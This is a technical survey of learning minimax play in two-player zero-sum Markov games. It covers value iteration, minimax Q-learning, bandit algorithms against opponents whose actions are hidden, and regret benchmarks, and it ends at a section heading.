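# Learning Minimax Play in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Against an Unobserved Opponent

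## Zero-sum Markov games and their minimax value

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models players who repeatedly act at the same time in a situation that their actions change. In the zero-sum version there are two players, and whatever one gains the other loses, as in a pursuit or a duel. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit with the first general dynamic model of a game. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought the model into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour from the rewards it collects.

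Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed laws, but an opponent may adapt or set traps. The best policy is therefore defined only relative to a particular opponent. A learner that controls one side of the game, and starts without knowing how the game's state changes or how the opponent chooses actions, can reasonably aim to earn at least the minimax value, which is the amount a player with full knowledge of the game could guarantee against any opponent.

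### The model

In the notation of *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (Cravic, Gast and Gaujal, 2023), the game has a finite number S of states, with A actions for the learner and B for the opponent. At each step, both players see the current state s. The learner picks an action a and the opponent an action b, neither knowing the other's choice. The learner receives a reward r(s,a,b) between 0 and 1, the opponent loses the same amount, and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a,b). If the opponent has only one action, the game is a Markov decision process, the usual model for a single agent.

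A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history of play, but the most important policies use only the current state from that history to assign a probability to each action. Game theorists call such a policy stationary if the probabilities for each state stay the same over time.

The players need some way to add up rewards over time. In an episodic game they play H steps, total the rewards and start afresh. In a discounted game they play for ever, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Since no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed M = 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Littman offers a more concrete reading of γ, as the chance that the game continues after each move. (A third criterion, long-run reward per step, raises difficulties of its own.)

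Whether a game is episodic or discounted affects how to play it well. In an episodic game, optimal play may depend on the step as well as the state, just as a football side one goal down plays differently with two minutes left than with eighty. In a discounted game, the future from a given state is the same at every step, and *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) proves that both players have stationary optimal policies.

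### Why the learner has to randomise

A game with one state that lasts one step is a matrix game, a table of rewards in which the learner picks the row and the opponent picks the column. Littman's example is rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Adding 1 to each reward and halving the result would bring the rewards between 0 and 1 without changing the best way to play. A learner who always makes the same choice, such as rock, loses every round once the opponent notices.

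Suppose instead that the learner plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities p, q and z, and wants to guarantee an average score of at least v. Against rock, paper wins and scissors loses, so the learner needs q − z ≥ v. Against paper the learner needs z − p ≥ v, and against scissors p − q ≥ v. Checking these pure actions is enough, because a mixed reply only averages over them. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3v, so no mix can guarantee more than 0, and playing each action with probability one third guarantees 0. Finding the largest v under linear constraints like these is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly for a matrix of moderate size.

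John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every finite matrix game. Write G for the matrix, x for the learner's mix and y for the opponent's. Then

max over x of min over y of xᵀGy = min over y of max over x of xᵀGy.

On the left, the learner commits to a mixed strategy first and the opponent replies; on the right, the order is reversed. Going first is no disadvantage with mixed strategies, although it can be with pure actions, since whoever reveals a hand first in rock, paper, scissors loses. Both sides equal the value of the matrix game, val(G).

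Optimal play can require randomness because the players move at the same time. Littman notes that in games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, some deterministic policy always does as well as the best random one.

### Values of states and of actions

Back in the full discounted game, let V*(s) be the most that the learner can guarantee itself, in expected discounted reward, starting from state s. Let Q*(s,a,b) be what the game is worth if the players choose a and b now and both play optimally afterwards. Write PV(s,a,b) for the average of V(s′) over the next state s′. The two functions then satisfy the Bellman optimality equations:

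Q*(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ PV*(s,a,b)

V*(s) = val(Q*(s,·,·))

The second equation treats the table of Q* at state s, with one row for each a and one column for each b, as a one-shot matrix game. Its entries already account for future play. In Renault's proof, the learner can secure at least the matrix's value by playing an optimal mixed strategy in this matrix now and an optimal strategy for the rest of the game from the next step on. By the same argument, the opponent can hold the learner to that value.

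A pair of policies, μ* for the learner and ν* for the opponent, is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by switching alone. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write the condition as two inequalities that hold at every state, for all policies μ and ν:

V(μ,ν*) ≤ V(μ*,ν*) ≤ V(μ*,ν)

where V(μ,ν) is the learner's expected discounted reward when the players use μ and ν. The right-hand inequality is the one that a learner cares about. Whatever the opponent does, μ* earns at least V*. This holds even against an opponent that remembers everything and adapts. Once the learner fixes μ*, the opponent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and memory does not help there. A game may have several Nash policies, but they all share one value.

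### Shapley's iteration

The Bellman equations are circular, since V* appears on both sides. Shapley's way round this was to start with any guess V and improve it with the operator T:

(TV)(s) = val(r(s,·,·) + γ PV(s,·,·))

*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) explains value iteration as backward induction. At the last step, only the present reward matters, so each state is worth the value of its reward matrix. One step earlier, each state is worth the value of a matrix that adds the expected discounted value of the next state to the present reward. If the iteration starts from zero, its nth iterate is therefore the value of the discounted game cut off after n steps.

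The iteration works because T is a γ-contraction, which means that applying it to any two guesses leaves a gap between them of at most γ times the original. The proof starts with the value of a matrix. If no entry of G differs from the matching entry of G′ by more than d, then val(G) and val(G′) differ by at most d. This is because the learner's optimal mix for G earns at most d less in G′ than in G against every reply, so val(G′) ≥ val(G) − d. Swapping the matrices gives the other direction.

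Now take two guesses V and W, and let ‖V − W‖ be their largest difference over all states. The matrices that T builds from them contain the same rewards and differ only in γPV and γPW. An average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them, so no entry differs by more than γ‖V − W‖. It follows that

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

If V and W were both fixed points, meaning that T left them unchanged, the left side would equal ‖V − W‖, which is possible with γ below 1 only if V = W. At least one fixed point exists because successive changes shrink geometrically, so the iterates converge. That fixed point is V*, and after n rounds the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error.

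A small example shows all this at work. There are two states, X and Y, each player has actions 1 and 2, and γ = 0.9. In X, matching actions pay 1 and the game stays in X, while differing actions pay 0 and lead to Y. In Y nothing pays, and the game returns to X whatever the players do. The matrix at X is:

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays 1** | 1 + 0.9 V(X) | 0.9 V(Y) |
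| **Learner plays 2** | 0.9 V(Y) | 1 + 0.9 V(X) |

By symmetry, the learner should play each action half the time, so the value of the matrix is the average of its two distinct entries. Each round therefore replaces V(X) with 0.5 + 0.45 V(X) + 0.45 V(Y) and V(Y) with 0.9 V(X), using the old values in both formulas.

| Round | V(X) | V(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
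| 3 | 1.029 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 0.926 |
| Fixed point | 3.448 | 3.103 |

The last row comes from substituting V(Y) = 0.9 V(X) into the first equation, which gives 0.145 V(X) = 0.5, so the values are about 3.45 at X and 3.10 at Y. The iteration converges slowly, taking 56 rounds to bring V(X) within 0.01 of its fixed-point value. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) shows how to bound the error without knowing the fixed point: a guess is never further from it than M times the change that one more round would make. The largest change between rounds 3 and 4 is about 0.27, so the third iterate is off by at most about 2.7, and its actual error is 2.45.

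The policy, however, is right from the first round, because the even mix solves the matrix game in every round. A player can therefore know how to play optimally without yet knowing the game's value.

A learner can earn more than the minimax value against some opponents. If the opponent always plays 1, a learner that also always plays 1 stays in X and collects the full 10. The Nash policy earns 3.45 against that opponent, the same as it earns against the strongest one. But a learner that always plays 1 earns nothing if the opponent switches to 2.

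Unlike the value of a matrix game, V* cannot in general be computed by solving a single linear program instead of iterating. Renault gives a game in which one pair of actions gives a reward of 0 and lets play continue, two pairs fix the reward at 1 forever, and the fourth fixes it at 0 forever. The game's value, scaled to a per-step figure, is 1/(1+√(1−γ)). This is irrational at γ = 0.9, but a linear program with rational coefficients has a rational optimum. Some methods for Markov decision processes also don't carry over directly to games. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it, and its natural extension to games evaluates the current pair of policies and then re-solves the matrices. Winnicki and Srikant recall that this version can fail to converge, and they fix it by having the players look several steps ahead.

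### Minimax Q-learning

Shapley's iteration needs r and P, which the learner does not have. Littman's minimax Q-learning replaces them with experience. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a,b). After playing a against b in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a,b) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,b) + α (r + γ V(s′))

It then solves the matrix game at s again, which gives a new V(s) and a new mixed strategy there. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Because the game draws s′ with the right probabilities, the sampled term r + γV(s′) is correct on average for the current V, and a shrinking α averages out the randomness. This is ordinary Q-learning, the standard method for a single agent, with val in place of a maximum over the learner's actions. The update uses b, so the learner must see what the opponent did. It also requires solving a linear program at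 every step, and Lagoudakis and Parr point out that Littman's main experiment must have required solving a million of them.

Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1. Their argument applies to any operator that, like val, never enlarges differences. Setting noise aside, an update leaves an entry with at most 1 − α of its old error plus αγ times the worst error in the table, and since γ is below 1 this keeps pulling the worst error down. The learning rates at each entry must add up to infinity, so that no starting error survives, while their squares add up to something finite, so that the noise dies away. (The schedule in Littman's own experiment shrank geometrically and would fail the first condition if run for ever.)

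The rates can sum to infinity only if the players try every combination of state, learner's action and opponent's action infinitely often, and the learner controls only part of that. In the example above, if the table starts at zero and the opponent always plays action 1, the entries for the opponent's action 2 never change. Because the learner guards against the worst column, its estimate of V(X) stays at 0, and the linear program gives it no reason to prefer its own action 1, although that action would win every round. Starting the table with high values fixes this case, and optimistic methods build on this idea. The problem is worse in Renault's game, because a single step may keep play in one state permanently.

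Littman tested the method on a soccer game played on a four-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. He trained each policy for a million steps, then froze it and trained a new challenger to beat it. A Nash policy should break even in this symmetric game. The two minimax Q-learning policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, and two policies from ordinary Q-learning won none. One of the ordinary Q-learning policies had won 76.3% of its games against a hand-built opponent, more than either minimax policy. The minimax policies were much harder to exploit, but they had not reached equilibrium after a million steps, even on such a small board.

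The convergence theorem does not show how many steps are enough. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) derived finite-time error bounds for the algorithm, noting that earlier work had mostly stopped at convergence in the limit. But Lee's analysis mainly treats alternating moves and assumes independent samples, so it does not address how a learner should gather them. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) still described the finite-time behaviour of minimax Q-learning as largely underexplored.

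Littman's learner explores by playing at random one time in five, indefinitely. It therefore keeps trying all of its own actions, but never fully follows the policy it has learned. In any game where random moves can be exploited, it keeps losing a fixed amount per step on average against a strong opponent, even with a perfect Q table. Convergence of Q does not bound this loss, or the rewards the learner gives up while its table is still wrong.

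## What the learner can see of its opponent

Minimax Q-learning works only if the learner sees b, the opponent's action. Many papers call the opponent unobserved, but they differ on whether the learner sees b. In the informed setting, it does. After a round of rock, paper, scissors, for example, the learner sees that the opponent chose rock but not the probabilities behind that choice, and seeing rock once is consistent with almost any mixed strategy. In the uninformed setting, the learner sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. It can tell from its reward that it lost the round, but it cannot work out which action the opponent played because it does not know the rules.

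*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls uninformed games "unknown". That term is easy to misread, because an informed learner also doesn't know at first how the states change. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the clearer term "uninformed".

Hidden actions are common in practice. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of radio transmitters that share a band and choose at the same moment without knowing one another's choices. Sometimes there is no clear list of actions to observe. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) treat the opponent as "nature", meaning everything the agent cannot predict, such as the people around a household robot or the other drivers on a road. They consider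 it unnatural to assume that the agent can see the actions of such an opponent.

A learner can also see more than the informed setting allows. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) studies opponents who reveal their whole policy at the end of each episode, so the learner can judge how its other policies would have done against that policy.

### Two neighbouring problems

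In self-play, one designer controls both players, usually in a simulator, and tries to find good policies in as few episodes as possible. The players' rewards during learning don't matter. The designer sees every action and can rely on both players to follow the algorithm. A learner facing a real opponent can't count on seeing the opponent's actions or on the opponent following the algorithm, and its losses during learning matter. Tian and colleagues point out that self-play is harder in one respect. The designer must also find a good policy for the opponent, so the number of episodes must grow with the number of opponent actions, B. A learner that needs a good policy only for itself may avoid this growth.

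Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, reverse the uninformed setting. The learner sees the opponent's actions but never a payoff, and does not know how states change. Their method works for symmetric games, in which swapping the two players' actions in a state reverses the sign of the payoff. If, over all visits to a state, the learner plays rock against paper as often as paper against rock, the payoffs from those rounds cancel, whatever they are. The learner therefore copies its opponent state by state, choosing actions that keep such pairs in balance. Over T episodes with n actions per player, the total payoff stays, in expectation, within order n√(TSH) of zero, the minimax value of a symmetric game.

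The copying learner does not need to know the transitions, because the payoffs cancel within each state. But it depends entirely on symmetry. In an arbitrary game, a learner that never sees a reward cannot determine which actions are good.

### What hidden actions cost

A learner that does not observe the opponent's action b cannot determine which entry of the table Q(s,a,b) to update. Tian and colleagues note that such a learner cannot learn the transition function even from infinitely many episodes.

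A small example shows why. Each episode starts in the same state. Each player chooses action 1 or 2, and the game moves to a winning state, which has reward 1, or a losing state, which has reward 0. Then the episode ends. The table gives the chance of reaching the winning state in two games.

| | First game, b = 1 | First game, b = 2 | Second game, b = 1 | Second game, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
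| **Learner plays 1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Learner plays 2** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose the opponent chooses its action by a fair coin toss in every episode. Each of the learner's actions then wins half the time in both games, so the learner's observations have the same distribution in both, however it plays and for however many episodes. An informed learner, which also sees the opponent's actions, would soon tell the games apart, because action 2 against b = 1 always wins in the first game but wins only half the time in the second.

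The two games have opposite minimax policies. In the first, always playing 1 guarantees the minimax value of 1/2, while always playing 2 guarantees only 0. In the second, the reverse is true. Even the minimax value can be impossible to learn. In a third game, where the learner wins whenever b = 1 and loses whenever b = 2, the same coin-tossing opponent produces the same observations, but the minimax value is 0.

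This rules out exploring for a while and then committing to a policy. After a million episodes against the coin-flipping opponent, the learner still has to guess which game it is in. If it commits to action 2 and the game is the first one, the opponent can switch to b = 2 and reduce the learner's payoff to zero. Playing an even mix would earn only 1/4 per episode against that switch in either of the first two games.

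However, while the opponent keeps tossing its coin, the learner earns 1/2 whatever it does, so it loses nothing relative to the minimax value. It needs to respond when its rewards fall, which is less demanding than learning the game.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, prove a result of this type for a team in which compromised members secretly replace their assigned actions. They construct two one-state games and an attacker whose behaviour makes the team's observations identical in both. The team earns the full minimax value in each game, but in at least one of them, the expected worst-case rewards of its policies over K episodes total at least K/2 less than the best achievable guarantee. No algorithm can avoid this shortfall, because the attacker never carries out the attack that would expose the policies'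 weakness.

An uninformed learner can still estimate an average. If the opponent uses policy ν, the learner's observations follow

P_ν(s′|s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b).

How useful this average is depends on whether ν stays the same.

### How the opponent may react

If the opponent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state and step, P_ν never changes. The learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and single-agent methods work whether or not the learner sees b.

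An opponent whose fixed rule depends on the history is much harder to learn against. Liu, Wang and Jin show that such an opponent can imitate any process with hidden states. In their construction, the learner and the opponent take turns, and the opponent's action determines the next state. The opponent chooses that state with the probabilities the hidden process would give after the same history. Competing with the best policy against such an opponent can take exponentially many episodes in H, even when the learner sees every action.

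An oblivious opponent may change its policy from one episode to the next, but not in response to what the learner did. An adaptive opponent may use everything that has happened so far. In the *Near-Optimal √K-Regret* paper, the adaptive opponent may also know the game and the learner's algorithm, and may even see the learner's policy for an episode before choosing its own, but it cannot foresee the random draws. By von Neumann's theorem, seeing the policy first does not let the opponent lower the expected payoff that an optimal mix guarantees the learner.

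Both 2026 papers on uninformed games restrict the opponent, within each episode, to a policy that depends only on the step and state. Sun and Wang note that including the history in the state would allow for more memory, but would make the number of states grow exponentially.

Matters change if the opponent sees the action the learner has actually drawn. Randomising no longer protects the learner, and the value of a state becomes

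V(s) = max over a of min over b of [r(s,a,b) + γ PV(s,a,b)].

An opponent that knows the learner's action in advance can always beat it at rock, paper, scissors, for example by playing paper against rock, so the value of the game to the learner drops from 0 to −1. In the earlier example with states X and Y, the learner scores only when the two actions match, so the opponent would always choose a different action and the value of X would fall from 3.45 to 0.

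Appel and Kosoy work with this lower value. They model a game with states by giving each state and action a set of possible distributions over the reward and the next state, from which nature picks one after the learner acts. They prove that over K episodes the learner's total shortfall from the value is at most Õ(H√(S³AK)). Here Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and the rewards are scaled so that an episode is worth at most 1. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They present the bound as an improvement, for large K, on Tian and colleagues' bound, which grows as K^(2/3).

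In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu and colleagues object that the two bounds use different benchmarks, and they are right for games with simultaneous moves. In the rock, paper, scissors example, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value against an opponent who sees the learner's hand is 0. No learner can earn less than that, so every learner meets a guarantee of earning close to it.

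Sun and Wang translate in the other direction by splitting each step in two. The learner moves first while the opponent has only a dummy action, and the game then records the learner's action as part of the state before the opponent moves. This turns a game in which the opponent replies to the learner's action into a formally simultaneous one with the same value, but with twice as many steps and up to SA states per step. Each state's matrix now has a single row or a single column. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out for turn-based games that solving such a matrix only requires picking its best entry, not solving a linear program.

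### One state with visible actions

In a game with one state and one step, only the reward matrix G is unknown. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, study the informed version, in which the learner sees both actions and a noisy reward after each round. Their upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm keeps an average for every entry of the matrix and adds an optimism bonus:

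G̃(a,b) = average reward seen at (a,b) + √(2 log(2T²AB) / n(a,b)).

Here T is the number of rounds, and n(a,b) is the number of times the players have chosen the pair (a,b), or 1 if they never have. In each round, the learner solves the matrix game G̃ and plays the resulting mixed strategy.

With high probability, every entry of G̃ is at least as large as the corresponding entry of G, so val(G̃) ≥ val(G). Under G̃, the learner's mix earns at least val(G̃) against any opponent. Its true expected reward therefore falls short of val(G) by at most the average gap between G̃ and G at the pairs played, which is at most about twice the bonus. A pair's bonus shrinks as 1/√n with its number of visits n, so its bonuses add up to about 2√n over n visits. Spreading T visits over AB pairs gives a total of order √(ABT). The learner's shortfall from T times the minimax value is thus Õ(√(ABT)), whatever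 the opponent does.

If the opponent never plays some column, its entries keep their large bonuses, which protect the learner just as high starting values do in minimax Q-learning. Thompson sampling, a popular alternative in single-agent problems, draws a random matrix from the learner's current beliefs and plays the best mix for it. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how it fails in a game with this matrix:

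| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays 1** | r | 0 |
| **Learner plays 2** | 0 | −1 |

The true r is 1, but the learner initially assigns equal probability to 1 and −1. The opponent always plays action 2, so the learner's observations never distinguish the two values. The learner draws r = −1 half the time, and then plays each of its two actions with probability 1/2. It therefore plays action 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time.

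### One state with hidden actions

If the learner cannot see the opponent's action b, it can keep an average reward only for each of its own actions, and these averages shift whenever the opponent changes its mixed strategy. The learner therefore needs an algorithm for adversarial bandits, the problem of choosing repeatedly among actions whose rewards an adversary may change every round. Exp3 is the best-known algorithm for this problem.

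Exp3 needs an estimate of what each action would have earned in round t, although the learner tried only one of them. Importance weighting provides it. If the learner played action i with probability x(i) and received reward r, its estimate for i is r/x(i), and its estimate for every other action is 0. Suppose it plays rock with probability 0.2 and wins a reward of 1. It credits rock with 5. It would play rock in only one such round in five, so the average credit is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is exactly what rock was worth. In general, the expected estimate for action i is

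x(i) · G(i,b)/x(i) = G(i,b),

and the learner can compute the estimate without knowing b or even how many actions the opponent has. Exp3 adds up the estimates over time and plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ρ × its total), where ρ is a learning rate. It also mixes in a little uniform play, because estimates for rarely played actions are very noisy.

The noise also explains the bound. The squared estimate for action i averages at most 1/x(i), where x(i) is the probability that the learner plays i, so the sum over its A actions, weighted by these probabilities, is at most A. Up to constants, the noise adds ρAT to the learner's total shortfall from the best single action in hindsight, and finding that action from an even start adds (log A)/ρ. Choosing ρ to balance the two terms gives a shortfall of order √(AT log A). The best single action earns at least as much as the Nash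 mix would have, and the Nash mix earns at least the minimax value, so the same bound holds for the shortfall from that value. In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*, Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025) recall the more general fact that a player with vanishing average regret secures the minimax value, whatever the opponent does.

| Setting | Algorithm | Shortfall from the minimax value over T rounds | Grows with opponent's actions? |
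|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | UCB on the matrix | Õ(√(ABT)) | Yes, as √B |
| Uninformed | Exp3 | O(√(AT log A)) | No |

The learner that sees less has the better bound, although seeing more can't hurt a learner, since it could ignore b and run Exp3. The difference matters most when there are several opponents, because B then counts their joint actions. Three opponents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions, which multiplies the UCB bound by about 32.

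In experiments, UCB usually did better against strong opponents. O'Donoghue and colleagues generated random games in which the learner had ten actions and the opponent five, and averaged each algorithm's results over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. One opponent changed its mix at random every 50 rounds. The other knew the matrix and the learner's mix and always chose the most damaging reply. They also tested ordinary single-agent UCB, which uses only what an uninformed learner sees but assumes that each action has a stable average reward.

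| | Mean reward, changing mix | Negative rewards, changing mix | Mean reward, best reply | Negative rewards, best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB on the matrix | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Ordinary UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |

Ordinary UCB earned the most against the harmless opponent but lost every round to the dangerous one. Exp3 did reasonably well against both, but it earned less than matrix UCB against an opponent playing the best reply, and it lost to matrix UCB on average when the two played rock, paper, scissors. Exp3 learns about each action separately and cannot use the structure of the matrix, a disadvantage that the worst-case bounds do not show.

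Those bounds can't improve on √T in general, because a matrix game in which the opponent has only one action is an ordinary bandit problem, but particular games can be easier. For the two-by-two matrix with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) shows that matrix UCB loses at least order √(T log T), while better algorithms lose only order (log T)².

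With a single state, hiding the opponent's actions does not make the shortfall grow faster with T. With several states, it causes a new difficulty because an action's worth also includes the value of the state it leads to. The learner has to estimate that value from rewards it earned there earlier, perhaps against a different policy. V-learning, which runs an adversarial bandit algorithm in every state, has to work with these outdated estimates.

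## What the learner's reward is compared with

Regret is the amount by which a learner's total reward falls short of a benchmark. The bounds for matrix games above use the minimax value as the benchmark, which is easy to reach against a weak opponent. Researchers have studied three other benchmarks, all usually higher. Depending on the benchmark, a learner can succeed in a moderate number of episodes or may need a number that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

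### Three benchmarks for one record of play

Suppose the players complete K episodes of H steps, all from the same starting state s₁. In episode k the learner uses the policy μᵏ and the opponent uses νᵏ, and within the episode both policies depend only on the step and the state. Let V(μ,ν) now stand for the learner's expected total reward in one episode, and V* for the minimax value of an episode. Nash-value regret is

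K·V* − Σₖ V(μᵏ,νᵏ).

External regret replaces the minimax value with the reward of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, against the policies the opponent actually used:

max over μ of Σₖ V(μ,νᵏ) − Σₖ V(μᵏ,νᵏ).

In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu and colleagues introduced a benchmark between these two, the empirical Nash value. It is the minimax value of a game in which the opponent may use, at each state, only policies that it used there in one of the K episodes. Backward induction computes it, starting from E = 0 after the last step:

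E_h(s) = max over x of min over k of Σ_{a,b} x(a) νᵏ_h(b|s) [r_h(s,a,b) + P_h E_{h+1}(s,a,b)].

h is the step and x is the learner's mix of actions at state s. Empirical Nash-value regret is K·E₁(s₁) − Σₖ V(μᵏ,νᵏ). In this imaginary game, the opponent can use its behaviour from episode 3 in one state and its behaviour from episode 70 in another.

The three benchmarks differ in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and over 1,000 rounds the opponent plays Rock 500 times and then Paper 500 times. The minimax value is 0.5 per round, so the minimax benchmark is 500.

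For the empirical benchmark, the opponent may choose only Rock or Paper. The learner should then never play Rock, because Paper earns more against either move. If it plays Paper with probability q and Scissors otherwise, it earns q against Rock and q/2 + (1 − q) against Paper. These rewards are equal at q = 2/3, so the learner can guarantee 2/3 per round, or about 667 in total.

In hindsight, always playing Rock would have earned 250, always playing Scissors 500 and always playing Paper 750. The external benchmark is therefore 750, because against a fixed record of play no mixed strategy can earn more in expectation than the best single action.

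| Learner's play | Reward | Nash-value regret | Empirical Nash-value regret | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix throughout | 500 | 0 | 167 | 250 |
| Paper throughout | 750 | −250 | −83 | 0 |
| Paper, then Scissors | 1,000 | −500 | −333 | −250 |

Nash-value regret is negative whenever the learner earns more than it could have guaranteed. An upper bound on this regret therefore gives a lower bound on the learner's total reward, but does not imply that the average reward approaches the minimax value. It also does not rule out a long losing streak. A learner that wins the first 500 rounds and loses the next 500 ends with a Nash-value regret of 0, and its regret is never positive at any point.

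The empirical benchmark depends on which policies the opponent used, not on how often it used them. If the opponent plays Rock 999 times and Paper once, the best fixed action earns 999.5, but the empirical benchmark is about 667. Replacing one Rock with Scissors lowers it to 500, because the opponent has now played all three actions. The measure is most useful against an opponent that uses one policy or a few similar ones.

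### The order of the three

For any record of play,

Nash-value regret ≤ empirical Nash-value regret ≤ external regret.

All three subtract the same reward, so only the benchmarks need comparing. The first inequality holds because the opponent has fewer choices in the empirical game. At the last step, a minimum over fewer policies cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them. If E is at least the minimax value at every state of step h + 1, then every entry of the matrix at step h is at least as large as in the real game. The opponent again has fewer choices, so E is also at least the minimax value at step h. By induction, E₁(s₁) ≥ V*.

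For the second inequality, let μ̂ be the policy that uses the maximising mix x at every state and step of the empirical game. For any episode k, suppose that μ̂ earns at least E against νᵏ from step h + 1 onwards. At step h it then earns at least the average of r + PE under its own mix and νᵏ. That average is at least E_h(s), which is its minimum over all K recorded policies. By induction, μ̂ earns at least E₁(s₁) against each νᵏ, and so at least K·E₁(s₁) in total. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much as μ̂.

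The argument depends only on the policies the players used, so it also holds if the opponent adapts. It requires the external benchmark to cover all policies that depend on step and state. A comparison with "always Rock" alone would give a benchmark of 250 in the example, below the minimax benchmark. Liu and colleagues note that empirical Nash-value regret and external regret coincide if the opponent uses the same policy in every episode. If that policy is also a Nash policy, all three regrets coincide.

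### A lock that the learner cannot see

With one state, Exp3 keeps external regret to order √(AT log A) without seeing the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues proved that this is impossible in a reasonable number of episodes when the game has several steps. Their construction works like a combination lock whose secret bit string X = (x₁,…,x_H) stays the same in every episode. The opponent draws a new random string Y = (y₁,…,y_H) each episode.

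At each step h the game is in one of two states, labelled 0 and 1. The state whose label equals y_h is live and the other is dead. The learner sees the label but not y_h, so it cannot tell whether its state is live. A coin toss decides whether the episode begins in a live state. From a live state, the action x_h ⊕ y_h leads to the next live state and the other action leads to a dead one, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. From a dead state, every action leads to another dead state. The learner receives a reward only at the end of the episode. This reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if the learner is in a live state after its last action, and with probability 1/2 − ε otherwise.

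One fixed policy opens the lock whatever Y is. In a state labelled w at step h, it plays w ⊕ x_h. In a live state w equals y_h, so the policy plays y_h ⊕ x_h, which is the right action. For example, if X = 101 and Y = 011, the live labels are 0, 1, 1 and the policy plays 1, 1, 0.

The learner has to find X, but the states it passes through don't help. The next label is y_{h+1} if the learner is still live and the opposite bit if it is not. Since y_{h+1} is a new random bit, both cases look like a fair coin toss. An action a_h in a state labelled w is a guess that x_h is a_h ⊕ w, so by the end of the episode the learner has guessed a whole string. Averaged over the opening coin toss, its chance of receiving the reward is 1/2 if every bit is right and 1/2 − ε if any bit is wrong, so getting all but one bit right is no better than getting them all wrong.

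Each episode is therefore one pull in a bandit problem with 2^H arms, one for each string, of which a single arm is better than the rest by ε. The average of n rewards has a random error of about 1/√n, so the learner needs about 1/ε² pulls to judge one arm and about 2^H/ε² to find the good one. Tian and colleagues set ε to √(2^H/K), which makes K episodes just too few. The learner then loses about ε in most episodes, or √(2^H K) altogether. When K is too small for that formula they cap ε at 1/4, and the loss is proportional to K. For any learner there is thus a game and an opponent for which external regret is at least

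Ω(min{√(2^H K), K}),

where Ω hides a constant factor. With H = 30 there are more than a billion strings, and a learner needs a number of episodes of that order before its average regret begins to fall. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the missing ingredient is information.

The last step is to turn the lock into a Markov game with fixed rules. Four opponent actions are enough to control the movement. The first keeps the label, the second switches it, the third keeps it only if the learner plays 0, and the fourth keeps it only if the learner plays 1. These cover every possible response to the learner's action, so an opponent that knows X and Y can imitate the lock exactly. It can control the final reward in a similar way.

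The minimax value of the same game is at most 1/2 − ε, because the opponent could make every state dead. Every policy earns at least that much against the lock. The empirical benchmark soon falls to the same level, because once the opponent has used both values of the last bit y_H, its record contains, for each label at the last step, a policy that makes the state with that label dead. A learner that never finds X therefore has large external regret but almost no regret against the minimax value or the empirical benchmark.

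The construction depends on hiding the opponent's actions. In a dead state, the opponent has to use one of its first two actions, because the learner's choice has no effect there. In a live state, the opponent has to use one of its other two. A learner that saw these actions would know when it had made a wrong choice, and could find X one bit at a time.

### Seeing the opponent's actions, or its policies

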